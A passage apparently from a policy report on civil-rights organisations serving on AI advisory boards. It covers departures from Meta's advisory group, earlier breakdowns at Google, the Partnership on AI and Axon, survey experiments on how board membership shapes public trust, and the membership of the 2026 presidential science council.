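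The heads of two signatories, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, were then also members of the Homeland Security board. Acting Secretary Huffman dismissed that board's members six days after the letter and less than two weeks after a company had bypassed another advisory body.

One signatory, the National Urban League, then left on 15 January. *Meta's Retreat From Civil Rights is a Betrayal of Trust and Progress* (Williams, 2025) quotes the league's president, Marc Morial, refusing to continue in "performative partnerships that lack genuine accountability". He called for independent public audits and measurable benchmarks for the new rules, and said he was still willing to meet Zuckerberg. Another signatory, Advancing Justice – AAJC, repeated the offer of expertise in *Asian Americans Advancing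 Justice* and did not announce a departure.

LDF stayed for three more months, then announced on 11 April that it was leaving, four days after fact-checking in the United States officially ended. Black Enterprise's *Legal Defense Fund Pulls Out Of Meta's Civil Rights Advisory Group* (2025) quotes a letter in which Todd Cox, LDF's associate director-counsel, wrote that many of the changes "directly conflict with guidance from LDF and partners". This is a more serious complaint than a missed meeting, because it means Meta had the group's advice and did the opposite. In a second letter, Cox reminded Meta that federal law on workplace discrimination still applied to it, whatever happened to its diversity programmes.

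### What leaving achieved

Neither departure led Meta to restore the old rules. The Leadership Conference, which had not signed the January letter, ran a public campaign that collected more than 16,000 signatures. In May, its president, Maya Wiley, wrote to Zuckerberg urging him to bring back fact-checking and full content moderation (*Leadership Conference letter to Meta on Content Moderation*, 2025).

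Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others had urged the board's members to resign together. The board stayed, and in April 2025 its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta's January changes. The board said Meta had announced them "hastily", without telling the public what human-rights checks the company had made. It recommended that Meta assess the effects on LGBTQ people and immigrants, and report on progress every six months.

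Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but can decline its policy recommendations. Meta's response, *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), marked the proposed assessment as "Assessing Feasibility". Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reported that Meta would not commit to substantive rule changes, and The Advocate later found that the word was still in the rules.

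Neither the groups that left nor the board that stayed managed to reverse Meta's decision. This suggests that Meta's reasons for the change mattered more than its advisers' tactics. Black Enterprise reported that some observers saw the new policies as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration. If they were right, losing a civil-rights group would have done Meta very little harm, so *d* in the calculation above would have been close to zero.

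Leaving freed the staff time LDF had spent on the group, and Meta could no longer cite LDF's membership when it defended its policies. The exchange of letters also put on record that Meta had received advice against changes of this kind.

In August 2025, Meta took on Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against diversity programmes, to advise on bias in its AI. Duffy explains in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that the role was part of a settlement. Starbuck had sued in April because Meta's chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. He gained the role within about four months of suing, while organisations that had advised Meta for nearly a decade did not get a phone call before a major policy change. Outside bargaining power seems to have influenced Meta more than years of advisory service.

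### Three earlier breakdowns

Members of other AI bodies had run into similar trouble, but for different reasons.

| Body | What broke | Who left | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council, 2019 | The roster | Google closed the whole council | No replacement with the same members |
| Partnership on AI, 2020 | Lack of influence over member companies | Access Now | The Partnership kept its neutral position on facial recognition |
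| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | The company ignored advice and skipped a promised consultation | 9 of 12 members | Axon halted the drone plan |
| Meta's advisory group, 2025 | The company ignored advice and did not consult | The National Urban League, then LDF | Meta kept its new rules |

Google's council closed before giving any advice. The best-known objection to its membership came from Google employees, who protested against Kay Coles James, then president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat.

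This case suggests that a wider range of opinions doesn't always make a board more legitimate. Appointing James could be defended as political balance, but some of the people whose rights were in question saw her as an opponent of those rights. A civil-rights leader who joins a board also lends credibility to the other appointments, so it makes sense to ask for the complete list of appointees before accepting.

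Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together, hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" (*We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*). It left about a year later, in October 2020. In its resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

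Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. Better procedure could not have fixed this disagreement, because the Partnership's members included both groups that campaigned for bans and companies that sold the technology, Amazon and Microsoft among them. The Partnership published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. An organisation that wants a ban will probably get little from a body that needs the sellers' agreement. Amazon and Microsoft did announce temporary halts to police sales in June 2020, but during nationwide protests, which put a different kind of pressure on them.

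Terah Lyons, who then ran the Partnership, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She said the Partnership had run programmes for only two years and that changing an industry takes longer. She pointed to Facebook and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes, and said other work had influenced how companies dealt with fairness and transparency, but declined to name those companies. Her point about time is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the Partnership's influence on unnamed companies, and it rarely disclosed which members had worked on its policy papers.

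In *Regulating Reality*, Claire Leibowicz, who worked on the Partnership's projects, answers the broader criticism of its closeness to industry. She notes that most of its partners have always been civil-society organisations, that many of them want to work with companies, and that its governing board balances industry with public-benefit groups. She regards tension over industry's role as typical of such bodies. This fairly answers the charge that companies dominate the membership, but not Access Now's complaint about what the companies did after the meetings.

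At Axon, the problem was that the company bypassed its board. Members had accepted from the start that they could only advise, and Axon had rejected their advice before. But on 2 June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, the company announced that it would develop Taser-armed drones to station in schools and other public places, with live camera surveillance. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, later told The Markup that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Smith defended the announcement as part of a public debate about school safety.

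Axon halted its Taser drone plan as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The company also faced pressure from the public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital-rights group, thanked the many people who had objected on social media and described the plan as thwarted "for now". That caution was sensible, since Axon later bought a company that makes military drones. Axon also set up a new advisory council, which Schuett and colleagues say gives feedback on a limited number of products.

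The contrast between Axon and Meta fits Hirschman's argument fairly well. Three-quarters of Axon's board left at once, four days after the announcement, while the drone was still a plan. At Meta, one organisation left in January and another in April, after the new rules had taken effect. Most of the signatories did not announce that they were leaving. A group departure in the first week would have been harder to ignore, though it might still have failed because Meta had stronger reasons to hold its position.

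### Whom does a civil-rights leader represent?

Wiley's claim to speak for other people rests on her role as president of the Leadership Conference, which describes itself in its letter to Zuckerberg as a coalition "charged by its diverse membership of more than 240 national organizations" to protect everyone's rights. Those members can object if she misstates their views, which gives her a better mandate than a famous individual would have. But Mayorkas chose her for the Homeland Security board, and he could have picked someone else from the same movement. A convener who wanted a firmer mandate could ask the coalition to nominate a delegate and report its members' views on each draft.

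The letterhead of Wiley's Leadership Conference includes two large unions, the Service Employees International Union and the National Education Association. The Homeland Security board had no union seat, so Wiley was probably the closest thing workers had to a representative on the board. The letterhead also includes Hewitt's Lawyers' Committee. The board's only two leaders of mainly civil-rights organisations therefore came from overlapping networks, and they added less variety than two leaders from separate networks would have.

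Legal organisations have a different kind of authority, because clients authorise their lawyers to bring particular cases. No membership elects the head of the Lawyers' Committee to speak on AI in general. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) can be mistaken for part of the NAACP, the much better-known membership organisation that founded it, but the two have been completely separate since 1957.

Some experts represent only themselves on these boards. Jennifer Lynch, who directed surveillance litigation at EFF, sat on Axon's board "in her personal capacity". EFF therefore remained free to campaign against the company's plan, and Axon could not claim EFF's endorsement. The Homeland Security board did not offer that option because all its members served as representatives.

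Even a broad coalition leaves some communities out. None of the 22 people on the Homeland Security board's first list led a disability, Latino, Native American, Asian American or LGBTQ organisation. Meta's group was broader, and the twelve signatories of its January letter included disability, Asian American, Muslim and LGBTQ organisations, but no specifically Latino or Native American one.

The Leadership Conference says its movement stays close to the people it speaks for. Its September 2026 essay collection, *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues), describes the contributors as advocates who "hear directly from communities too often pushed to the margins". That may well be true, but a board should still check whom each organisation consulted. The same check would also suit the companies, whose representatives may not have consulted their own engineers.

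### Does money from technology companies matter?

A civil-rights group that depends on a company's donations has more to lose by resigning, so its threat to leave is less believable. It may also hesitate to criticise the donor or to support rules that the whole industry opposes. A small grant from a company with no interest in the subject is much less worrying than a large one from a company whose product the board is discussing.

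None of this shows that funding has changed what any member of the Homeland Security board said. The closest evidence is Kanter and Mankowitz's FDA study, which found industry funding for some patient and consumer representatives but did not test whether it affected votes.

An organisation's actions are a better guide to its independence than its general assurances. The Lawyers' Committee signed the letter to Meta in January 2025 and helped sue the company the next month. LDF gave up its access. These actions are good evidence that advising Meta had not silenced either group, but weaker evidence of how they would treat another company.

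Funding can also affect the forum itself. Leibowicz explains that companies support the Partnership on AI through charitable donations, while public-benefit groups pay no dues and philanthropy provides a growing share of the Partnership's income. Free membership helps small organisations take part, but it also means that the Partnership relies on some of the companies whose conduct its nonprofit members want to change.

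The Homeland Security board had no disclosure rule for either its civil-rights leaders or its chief executives. A good rule would require every member to publish large donations or payments from companies with a stake in the board's work. Asking this only of the nonprofits would be unfair, because the executives draw their salaries from those companies.

### Civil-rights positions in 2026

Some people still favour joining such bodies despite the failures at Meta and Homeland Security. In March, the founder of a data-driven equity organisation and the head of a large hiring platform argued in a joint article for Fortune (2026) that AI will benefit everyone only if people with different knowledge, experience and stakes work on it together. In October, The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint published *Responsible AI Development Requires a Seat at the Table for Black America* (2026).

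Civil-rights leaders have a good historical reason to join. Word In Black's *Is AI Hurting Black America?* (2026), on a debate among experts that June, describes how Black communities have heard promises of jobs and investment before, from interstate highways to social media. Too often they bore the environmental, economic and social harm while other people got the rewards. A leader who expects this to happen again will want to be present when officials decide who bears the harm. The same history is also a reason to ask what power a board seat carries.

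The Leadership Conference has tried reversing the roles, convening the work and controlling the agenda itself while companies supplied technical knowledge. Its Center for Civil Rights and Technology wrote an "Innovation Framework" for companies that invest in, build or use AI, with four basic values and ten sets of recommendations that follow a system from development to deployment. Leading developers contributed, along with civil-society and academic experts, according to the centre's *Industry Accountability*. The framework is voluntary, like the Homeland Security one, but no official could cancel it by dismissing its authors.

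The September collection addresses companies directly. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who leads the centre, writes that they must earn the public's trust and that civil rights are "a catalyst for growth". Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, advises employers to question vendors before buying, test hiring tools on their own data and keep monitoring the effects. She also wants employers to give workers a say in the AI they adopt, which moves some of the discussion from a national board to the workplace, where the people affected can speak for themselves.

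Hewitt argues in his essay in the collection that state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable and protecting civil rights. His organisation, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, has been putting that idea into practice. Its report *Discriminatory Denial of Service*, listed on its *Digital Justice Initiative Legislation* page, applies state public-accommodations laws to online commerce. These laws bar businesses that serve the public from discriminating among customers.

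The suit against Meta takes the same approach, using the local law of Washington, D.C. The Lawyers' Committee and its client, the Equal Rights Center, allege that Meta's advertising system disproportionately shows ads for for-profit colleges to Black users. The Lawyers' Committee's announcement, *New Lawsuit Challenges Big Tech Firm Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, quoted a report in which Meta acknowledged that personalisation systems "could lead to unfair outcomes". A judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2025, the Lawyers' Committee reported in *D.C. Court Allows ERC's Lawsuit Against Meta Over Algorithmic Bias to Proceed* (2025). In Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, a former Lawyers' Committee staff member sees the decision as a model for other states.

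A group can follow Hewitt's approach and still join a board. A group that can sue has more influence there, because the company knows the group can continue the dispute after resigning. But lawsuits usually start after the harm. The July ruling let the Meta case go forward without finding that the company had discriminated, and by then the ads at issue had already reached people. An adviser who saw the system early might have raised the problem before launch, although Meta could have ignored the advice.

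## Does the public trust a board more when both sides sit on it?

A threat by civil-rights leaders to resign can worry a board's convener only if the public would trust the board less without them. Researchers have tested a version of that assumption in several countries, mostly for parliamentary hearings and environmental regulators. People generally rate a process more highly when both business and public-interest groups take part, but how much more depends heavily on the balance between the two.

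### How an experiment isolates membership

A survey experiment can measure how much a board's membership affects people's ratings of it. The researcher writes several versions of one scenario that differ only in who takes part, and a computer randomly assigns one to each respondent. In a large sample, the people who read each version will be much alike in age, politics and everything else, so a clear gap between their average ratings comes from the membership. A poll comparing two real boards could not show this effect, because people might prefer one board for other reasons, such as liking the minister who set it up or having read a friendly article about it.

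A conjoint experiment varies several features independently of one another. Suppose one varies whether a board is balanced and whether its advice favours companies. In this example, balanced boards score 3.6 out of 5 when the advice goes against companies and 3.0 when it favours them, while unbalanced boards score 3.2 and 2.2. The effect of balance is the average for balanced boards (3.3) minus the average for unbalanced ones (2.7), or 0.6. The effect is larger when the advice favours companies (0.8) than when it goes against them (0.4).

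Someone who hears that companies dominated a board will probably assume that the companies also got the advice they wanted. Researchers can separate the effect of who took part from the effect of which side the advice favored by stating the advice in the scenario and having a computer pick it at random.

### Hearings with business and cause groups

The most detailed evidence comes from Rasmussen and Reher's *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, which reports a 2019 survey of 3,048 people in the UK, 3,179 in the United States and 3,130 in Germany. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to fit a theory to the results. Each person read two scenarios about hearings in their own national parliament. One was about tax cuts for hybrid-car makers, with environmental groups as the cause groups, and the other was about limits on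 sugar in drinks, with consumer groups in that role.

The scenarios differed in whether parliament invited equal numbers from both sides, more from one side, or nobody from either. They also differed in whether parliament adopted the policy, which side the decision suited, and what most of the public wanted. Respondents then said, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that the process was fair, that it was democratic, and that policymakers had taken all relevant views into account.

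A balanced hearing scored 0.95 points higher than one with neither side. A hearing where cause groups outnumbered business scored 0.33 points lower than a balanced one, and a hearing where business outnumbered cause groups scored 0.49 points lower. The gain over a hearing with neither side was therefore about two-thirds as large as in a balanced hearing when cause groups dominated, and about half as large when business did.

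The table adds up the estimates in Rasmussen and Reher's model for different combinations of hearing and decision. The figures are in points, relative to a balanced hearing whose result suited both sides.

| Who testified | Decision suited both sides | Suited business only | Suited cause groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| More cause groups | −0.35 | −0.54 | −0.51 |
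| More business groups | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.53 |
| Neither side | −0.98 | −1.25 | −1.07 |

A favourable decision did not generally make up for an unequal hearing. When business dominated but cause groups got the decision they wanted, the score was still about half a point below the best case. Business dominance appeared to lower the score slightly less in that situation, but the difference was not statistically significant. It lowered the score significantly more when business also got the decision it wanted.

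Rasmussen and Reher also asked the British and American respondents what they thought of each kind of group. People who considered business and cause groups about equally rich and equally representative of society hardly minded which side dominated. Those who saw business as much richer or much less representative minded more. If this carries over to AI, the public might trust a board full of frontier developers less than one full of ordinary businesses, since most people would presumably consider Microsoft and Nvidia rich.

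Average ratings hide some large differences between people. Rasmussen and Reher (2024), in *Public opinion towards interest groups*, used the same experiments to compare respondents by their trust in each side, their involvement in groups and their politics. Among people who trusted cause groups most and business least, a hearing dominated by business scored 0.67 points lower than one dominated by cause groups. People who trusted business most and cause groups least rated the business-dominated hearing 0.54 points higher.

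Left-wing respondents, and those active only in cause groups, also objected more when business dominated than when cause groups did. Right-wing respondents, and those active only in business groups, rated the two kinds of imbalance about the same. Under-representing cause groups therefore seems to upset their supporters but please few people on the other side, apart from those who strongly trust business and distrust cause groups.

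### An industry majority on the EPA's science board

Unlike parliamentary witnesses, who give evidence for an afternoon, board members serve for years. Drummond, Gray and colleagues studied one such board, the Science Advisory Board of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in an experiment published in 2020 as *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*. In 2017 the EPA had barred scientists who held its grants from serving, which reduced the share of academics on the board and raised industry's share.

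Drummond and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of 900 US adults. Each person considered a board on which industry scientists held 80, 50 or 20 percent of the seats and academic scientists held the rest, then rated it on seven-point scales.

People thought the academic-majority board was less likely than the industry-majority board to promote business interests, by 0.83 points. They rated it higher on promoting human health (by 0.38 points), promoting environmental health (0.47), using the best available science (0.32) and making unbiased recommendations (0.44). The evenly split board usually scored between the other two. It scored 0.51 points lower than the industry-majority board on promoting business interests, but only 0.28 points higher on making unbiased recommendations.

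That second advantage of the split board depends on statistical adjustments. The figures above adjust for respondents' values and backgrounds, including how closely they thought their values matched those of industry and academic scientists. When Drummond and colleagues left out these adjustments, people still thought the split board less likely to promote business interests. But its advantages on human health and unbiased recommendations were no longer statistically significant, which left it with no significant advantage on any of the other four questions. The academic majority's advantages shrank but remained significant.

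The analysis compared respondents by their position on a scale from conservative to liberal, not by their party. For someone of average ideology, an academic majority raised the board's rating for unbiased advice by 0.44 points. The gain implied by the model is about 0.88 points for someone two steps more liberal and almost zero for someone two steps more conservative. Conservatives were also more likely than liberals to think that the board would promote business interests, whoever sat on it, though they may not have meant this as a criticism.

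These results don't quite match those for parliamentary hearings, where equal numbers did best. One likely reason is that many people see academics as neutral experts but environmental groups as one side of an argument. If trust is the only goal, adding academics might therefore work better than matching each chief executive with a campaigner, at least among liberals. But this experiment included no civil-rights or other public-interest members, so we can't tell from it how they would compare.

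### Citizens and company leaders

A voluntary guideline needs the approval of companies as well as the public, and Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making*, studied both groups in Belgium. They gave each of 2,138 citizens and 228 company leaders one of five versions of a newspaper article about an invented proposal by the European Environment Agency to make all food packaging organic. The rule would help the environment but raise costs for companies and possibly prices for shoppers.

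Respondents rated how the agency had made the decision. The table shows the predicted scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the article reported | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| No consultation | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Committee with business groups only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Committee with consumer groups only | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Committee with both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Consultation open to anyone | 0.44 | 0.39 |

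Citizens and company leaders both gave their highest average rating to the committee that included both business and consumer groups. Citizens clearly preferred it even to an open consultation. Among company leaders, its lead over the open consultation and the business-only committee was too small to be statistically reliable in such a small sample. Citizens thought a committee of only business groups was no better than consulting nobody, and company leaders thought the same about a committee of only consumer groups.

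Adding consumer groups did not seem to put companies off, which is encouraging for anyone setting up a mixed board. But the committee's membership hardly changed how the same respondents rated the packaging rule itself, which citizens scored at about 0.7 and company leaders at about 0.6. People can approve of how a board was put together without becoming more willing to accept its advice.

There may be an indirect effect, since citizens who thought well of the process also tended to accept the rule. The link was strongest on the right, where people liked the rule least. The most right-wing citizens had a predicted acceptance of 0.80 if they rated the process highly and 0.36 if they rated it poorly. Beyers and Arras warn against treating this as cause and effect, since people who like a decision may rate the process more highly because of it.

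Conveners hope that companies will feel bound by a text they helped to write, but this experiment provides little evidence that they will. The test was indirect, because the company leaders only read about other people taking part. They also ran businesses such as restaurants, food shops and packaging firms, and only 4.4 percent of the companies invited joined the experiment. The head of a frontier developer who has spent months on a board might react differently.

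### Being heard without having a seat

People may trust a mixed board partly because it listens to both sides, which a board can do without making them members. Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, invented an advisory board on carbon capture and storage, which keeps carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by storing it underground. Neither environmental groups nor industrial organisations had seats on the board. Forty students at Leiden University read either that the board had let these groups give their opinions or that it had not.

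Students who read that the board had listened rated its trustworthiness 4.71 out of 7, compared with 3.82 among the other students. The students gave these ratings before learning what the board had advised. Those who read that the board had listened were also more willing to accept its advice (5.62 versus 4.61), whether it recommended the technology or opposed it.

According to Terwel, most people can't judge a complex technology for themselves, so they judge the decision-makers instead and take a willingness to listen as a sign of trustworthiness. The students' answers fit this explanation, because whether the board had listened no longer had a significant direct effect on acceptance once Terwel accounted for trust.

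Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) reported three experiments, all with students, and found that giving different groups an equal chance to speak created more trust. Rasmussen and Reher note that whether industry or environmental groups dominated made no significant difference in that research. This may not conflict with their own results, in which the gap between the two kinds of imbalance was only 0.17 points. A small student experiment could easily miss a gap that size, because forty students are too few to support a precise estimate.

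The acceptance results are harder to reconcile with those from Belgium, where membership did not change people's view of the packaging rule. The Belgians may have had firmer opinions about plastic than the students had about carbon storage. If so, a board's membership would matter most for advice on technical questions that people have not yet thought much about, which probably include much of AI policy.

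These findings support Vergnolle's proposal to hear companies as witnesses without giving them permanent seats. The parliamentary witnesses in Rasmussen and Reher's study had no seats either. A convener might therefore gain much of the public's trust by hearing equal numbers of witnesses from companies and civil-rights groups, and leaving the recommendations to people with less at stake. None of these experiments compared that arrangement directly with a mixed board.

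*Valuing Administrative Democracy* (Feinstein and Walters, 2026) reports experiments with 5,805 people on how US agencies make rules. The usual practice of publishing a proposal and inviting comments had the weakest effect. People responded more strongly when the agency sought a balanced set of commenters, appointed a public advocate, or arranged discussions among diverse stakeholders or randomly selected citizens. They were willing to wait well beyond the usual time for a rule if the agency used the methods they liked best. Delay is therefore a weaker argument against a more open process than officials might assume.

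In *Does diversity matter?*, Aizenberg and Rimkutė distinguish who takes part from the reason participants give for being there. Their design for EU agencies varies four kinds of participant (officials, elected representatives, professional stakeholders and citizens) and four claims to authority, such as expertise or democratic representation, and they expect both to matter. The convener of an AI board could likewise introduce a chief executive either as an expert on frontier models or as a representative of the industry.

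### Adding members and taking them away

Membership had much less effect when people saw only one version of a delegation and had no reason to think about who was missing. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, tested how the public reacts to the people countries send to climate negotiations. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, describes their three experiments, with participants recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

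When participants chose a five-person delegation themselves, most picked a fairly even mix of officials and outsiders. In the next experiment, some participants saw a delegation of officials alone, and others saw one that also had an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Participants rated the two delegations nearly the same for transparency, representation and likely effectiveness. They somewhat distrusted the business representatives, but rated environmental groups, scientists and officials about equally.

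In the last experiment, participants rated one of these delegations and then learned that its membership would change the following year. Their ratings fell sharply when outsiders were about to lose their places and rose substantially when outsiders were about to join.

So a convener may gain little public trust by seating civil-rights leaders from the start, but lose a lot by removing them later. That would strengthen any threat they made to resign. The evidence is only suggestive, because participants in the last experiment read about governments excluding groups, not about groups walking out, and they gave their ratings immediately after hearing about the change. When the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its AI board in January 2025, it dismissed the company members too, so the public never reacted to a board that had lost only its civil-rights members.

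### What people want from AI governance

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent made nine choices, each between two proposals for regulating AI. The choices covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. The preference for governments over technology firms was only about a quarter as large. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the United States preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms,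 and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents also had no clear preference between governments and firms on AI in the workplace.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not test the effect of membership. No proposal came from a mixed board, and no scenario said who would advise the government. The answers also don't show which of the two options people would think a mixed board resembles. A cabinet secretary chaired the Homeland Security board, which might make it look like government, but companies held most of its seats. Someone who wants governments to write AI rules could welcome such a board as public oversight or reject it as self-regulation.

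The preference for safety may be more useful to someone setting up a board. It was four times as large as the preference for government authority, so people might care more about whether a board takes safety seriously than about who sits on it. This is a guess, because no respondent had to choose between a balanced board with weak advice and an unbalanced one with strong advice.

### From a scenario to a real board

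In most of these experiments, the cause groups worked on the environment or consumer protection. People might react differently to civil-rights groups, particularly in the United States, where race and discrimination are politically divisive. The communities these groups speak for might trust them more than they would an environmental group, while people who oppose their wider aims might trust them less. An average across the whole population could hide both effects.

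Participants in the experiments also learn which groups are involved, which they would rarely learn from the news. Rasmussen and Reher acknowledge that citizens are not always aware of which groups take part in policymaking. Few people could probably name anyone on an AI advisory board, and those who could would be more likely to name Sam Altman than Maya Wiley. One headline about the Homeland Security board mentioned "big tech execs", and another mentioned OpenAI's founder. Someone who read only those headlines would have thought of it as a company board, even though civil-rights leaders also sat on it.

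Some scenarios also make a lack of consultation look unusually bad. In a trial run by Beyers and Arras, one version of the article shown to respondents did not mention consultation, and many respondents complained that they could not answer questions about it. The final version said that neither business nor consumer groups had taken part. A government that consults nobody seldom announces it, so the gap between a mixed committee and no consultation may be smaller in practice.

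Rasmussen and Reher's measure has a related problem. One of its three statements was that policymakers had considered the views of all relevant actors, and a respondent who had just read that parliament invited neither side could hardly agree. But Rasmussen and Reher found similar effects when they analysed each statement separately, so that statement does not explain the whole result.

Evidence from real institutions is less favourable. Beyers and Arras cite an analysis of survey data from 26 countries in which the United Nations' legitimacy depended largely on people's confidence in its results, and consultation arrangements made no difference. If an AI board lasts for years, its legitimacy might similarly come to depend less on who sits on it and more on whether its advice seems to work.

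The experiments also reveal little about exactly how many seats each side needs, because Rasmussen and Reher compared balance with dominance by one side and did not test a range of ratios. The business-heavy hearing is the closest match for the Homeland Security board, but the results don't show whether two extra civil-rights leaders would have raised public trust in that board, or whether it would have needed eight.

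### Trust that a board has not earned

Readers can learn from a membership list who could have influenced a board's advice, but not who actually did. If a survey described only the membership, respondents would give the invented grid council, whose members got one developer's draft the night before the vote, the same score as a council whose members had spent six months writing the text together.

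Rasmussen and Reher's figures show how a convener could take advantage of this. In their model, a balanced hearing followed by a decision that suited only business scored 0.23 points below the best case, while a business-heavy hearing scored 0.50 points below it even when the decision suited both sides. So inviting cause groups in equal numbers and then ignoring them loses less public approval than inviting too few and giving them what they want. This is unsurprising, because the questions were about the process. But when critics of mixed boards talk about co-optation, they have in mind this kind of approval, gained by inviting groups without acting on their views.

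Respondents' reaction is sensible. As Terwel suggests, people who can't evaluate a test of a frontier model can reasonably ask who took part. But the convener chooses the participants, and can include both sides without giving either any influence. Beyers and Arras similarly warn, in discussing their own results, that the way policymakers and the media describe a process could leave citizens open to manipulation.

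The public can also trust a board less than it deserves. Liberals in the EPA experiment gave the industry-majority board lower ratings without seeing any of its advice, and some industry-majority boards may do careful work. The convener could infer from a low score that the public distrusted the board, but not that the board's advice was biased.

A better experiment would vary the members' powers as well as who sits on the board. Some respondents would read that the civil-rights members helped to write the first draft, could publish a dissent, or were entitled to a written answer from the minister. Others would read about the same members without those powers. If trust rose with the powers, conveners would have a practical reason to grant them. But if it rose only with the number of civil-rights leaders, a convener who wanted only public approval could appoint them without granting those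 powers.

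## How do AI bodies with other mixes of members compare?

The five AI bodies below range from one run by government officials to one whose first members were nearly all executives or investors. On the Homeland Security board, by comparison, companies held 13 of the 22 seats. The five bodies also differ in who set them up, what they were for and how much the public could see, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of membership as an experiment could.

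| Body | Who chose the members | Mix | Mandate | Openness | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, 2026 | The US president | 12 executives or investors and 1 university researcher at first | Advise the president on science and technology | FACA applies, so meetings are normally open | Critics objected to the shortage of scientists |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | The US president | Almost all senior officials | Coordinate federal AI policy, at first for 120 days | White House summaries of meetings | Doubts about its lack of legal powers |
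| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018 to 2020 | The European Commission, after an open call | 52 people from companies, universities and civil society | Write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations | Published a draft and took public comments | Praise for the guidelines, and one member's charge of "ethics washing" |
| Advisory Forum under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission, under a legal rule on balance | Commercial and non-commercial interests, plus five permanent members | Advise on carrying out the Act | Must publish a yearly report | Too early to judge |
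| US Senate AI forums, 2023 | Four senators | Chief executives with civil-rights, labour and academic guests | Inform senators | Closed to press and public | Objections to the secrecy, then to the roadmap |

### The science council of 2026

President Donald Trump announced the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (the science council) on 25 March 2026. The members listed in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Two others run nuclear-energy companies. The only university researcher is John Martinis, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize in 2025.

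None of the science council's first 13 members was a civil-rights or union leader, so it did not start out as a mixed board. Almost all of them came from business, including Huang and Su, who had both sat on the Homeland Security board with eight other technology executives.

Earlier presidents also appointed people from industry, but Taylor notes that these tended to be chief technology officers and heads of research. Of the 15 people who served during Trump's first term, eight were university scientists and only two were chief executives. President Biden's council had 28 members, 19 of them academic researchers, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. A chief executive can promise that the company will fix a failing system, but a head of research can usually say more about why it fails, which seems more useful to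 a council whose job is scientific advice.

Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the council had no biologist and only one university researcher. He thought this left the country badly prepared for advances in biotechnology. The lack of a biologist became more awkward in October, when officials asked the council to study AI's risks to biosecurity.

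The White House science office defended the choice of members by calling them "the Nation's foremost luminaries in science and technology", according to Goldman (2026) in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*. Michael Kratsios, who directs that office, said the council would look at how new technologies affect American workers and how the country can stay ahead. Some outsiders partly agreed. Laura Greene, a physicist on Biden's council, praised Martinis and Su as outstanding in both science and technology. Su has a doctorate in electrical engineering, and the heads of the two nuclear companies have doctorates in their fields, so counting university posts understates the council's scientific training.

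Kenny Evans, who studies science policy at Rice University, told *Nature* that a president's council usually reflects the president's priorities, and that Trump's council had expertise "narrowly focused on AI, quantum and nuclear fusion". If so, its members are suited to the questions Trump wants to ask, but less suited to pointing out questions he has missed, which is one reason for having outside advisers.

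The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House said in March that it would appoint more soon. Even if all 11 remaining seats went to university researchers, they would only match the 12 executives and investors in number. The members may also have less influence on the council's reports than the membership list suggests, because subcommittees do most of the council's work and staff at a federally funded research centre largely prepare the reports. Those staff could supply the missing expertise in biology, but the members would still decide which recommendations to endorse.

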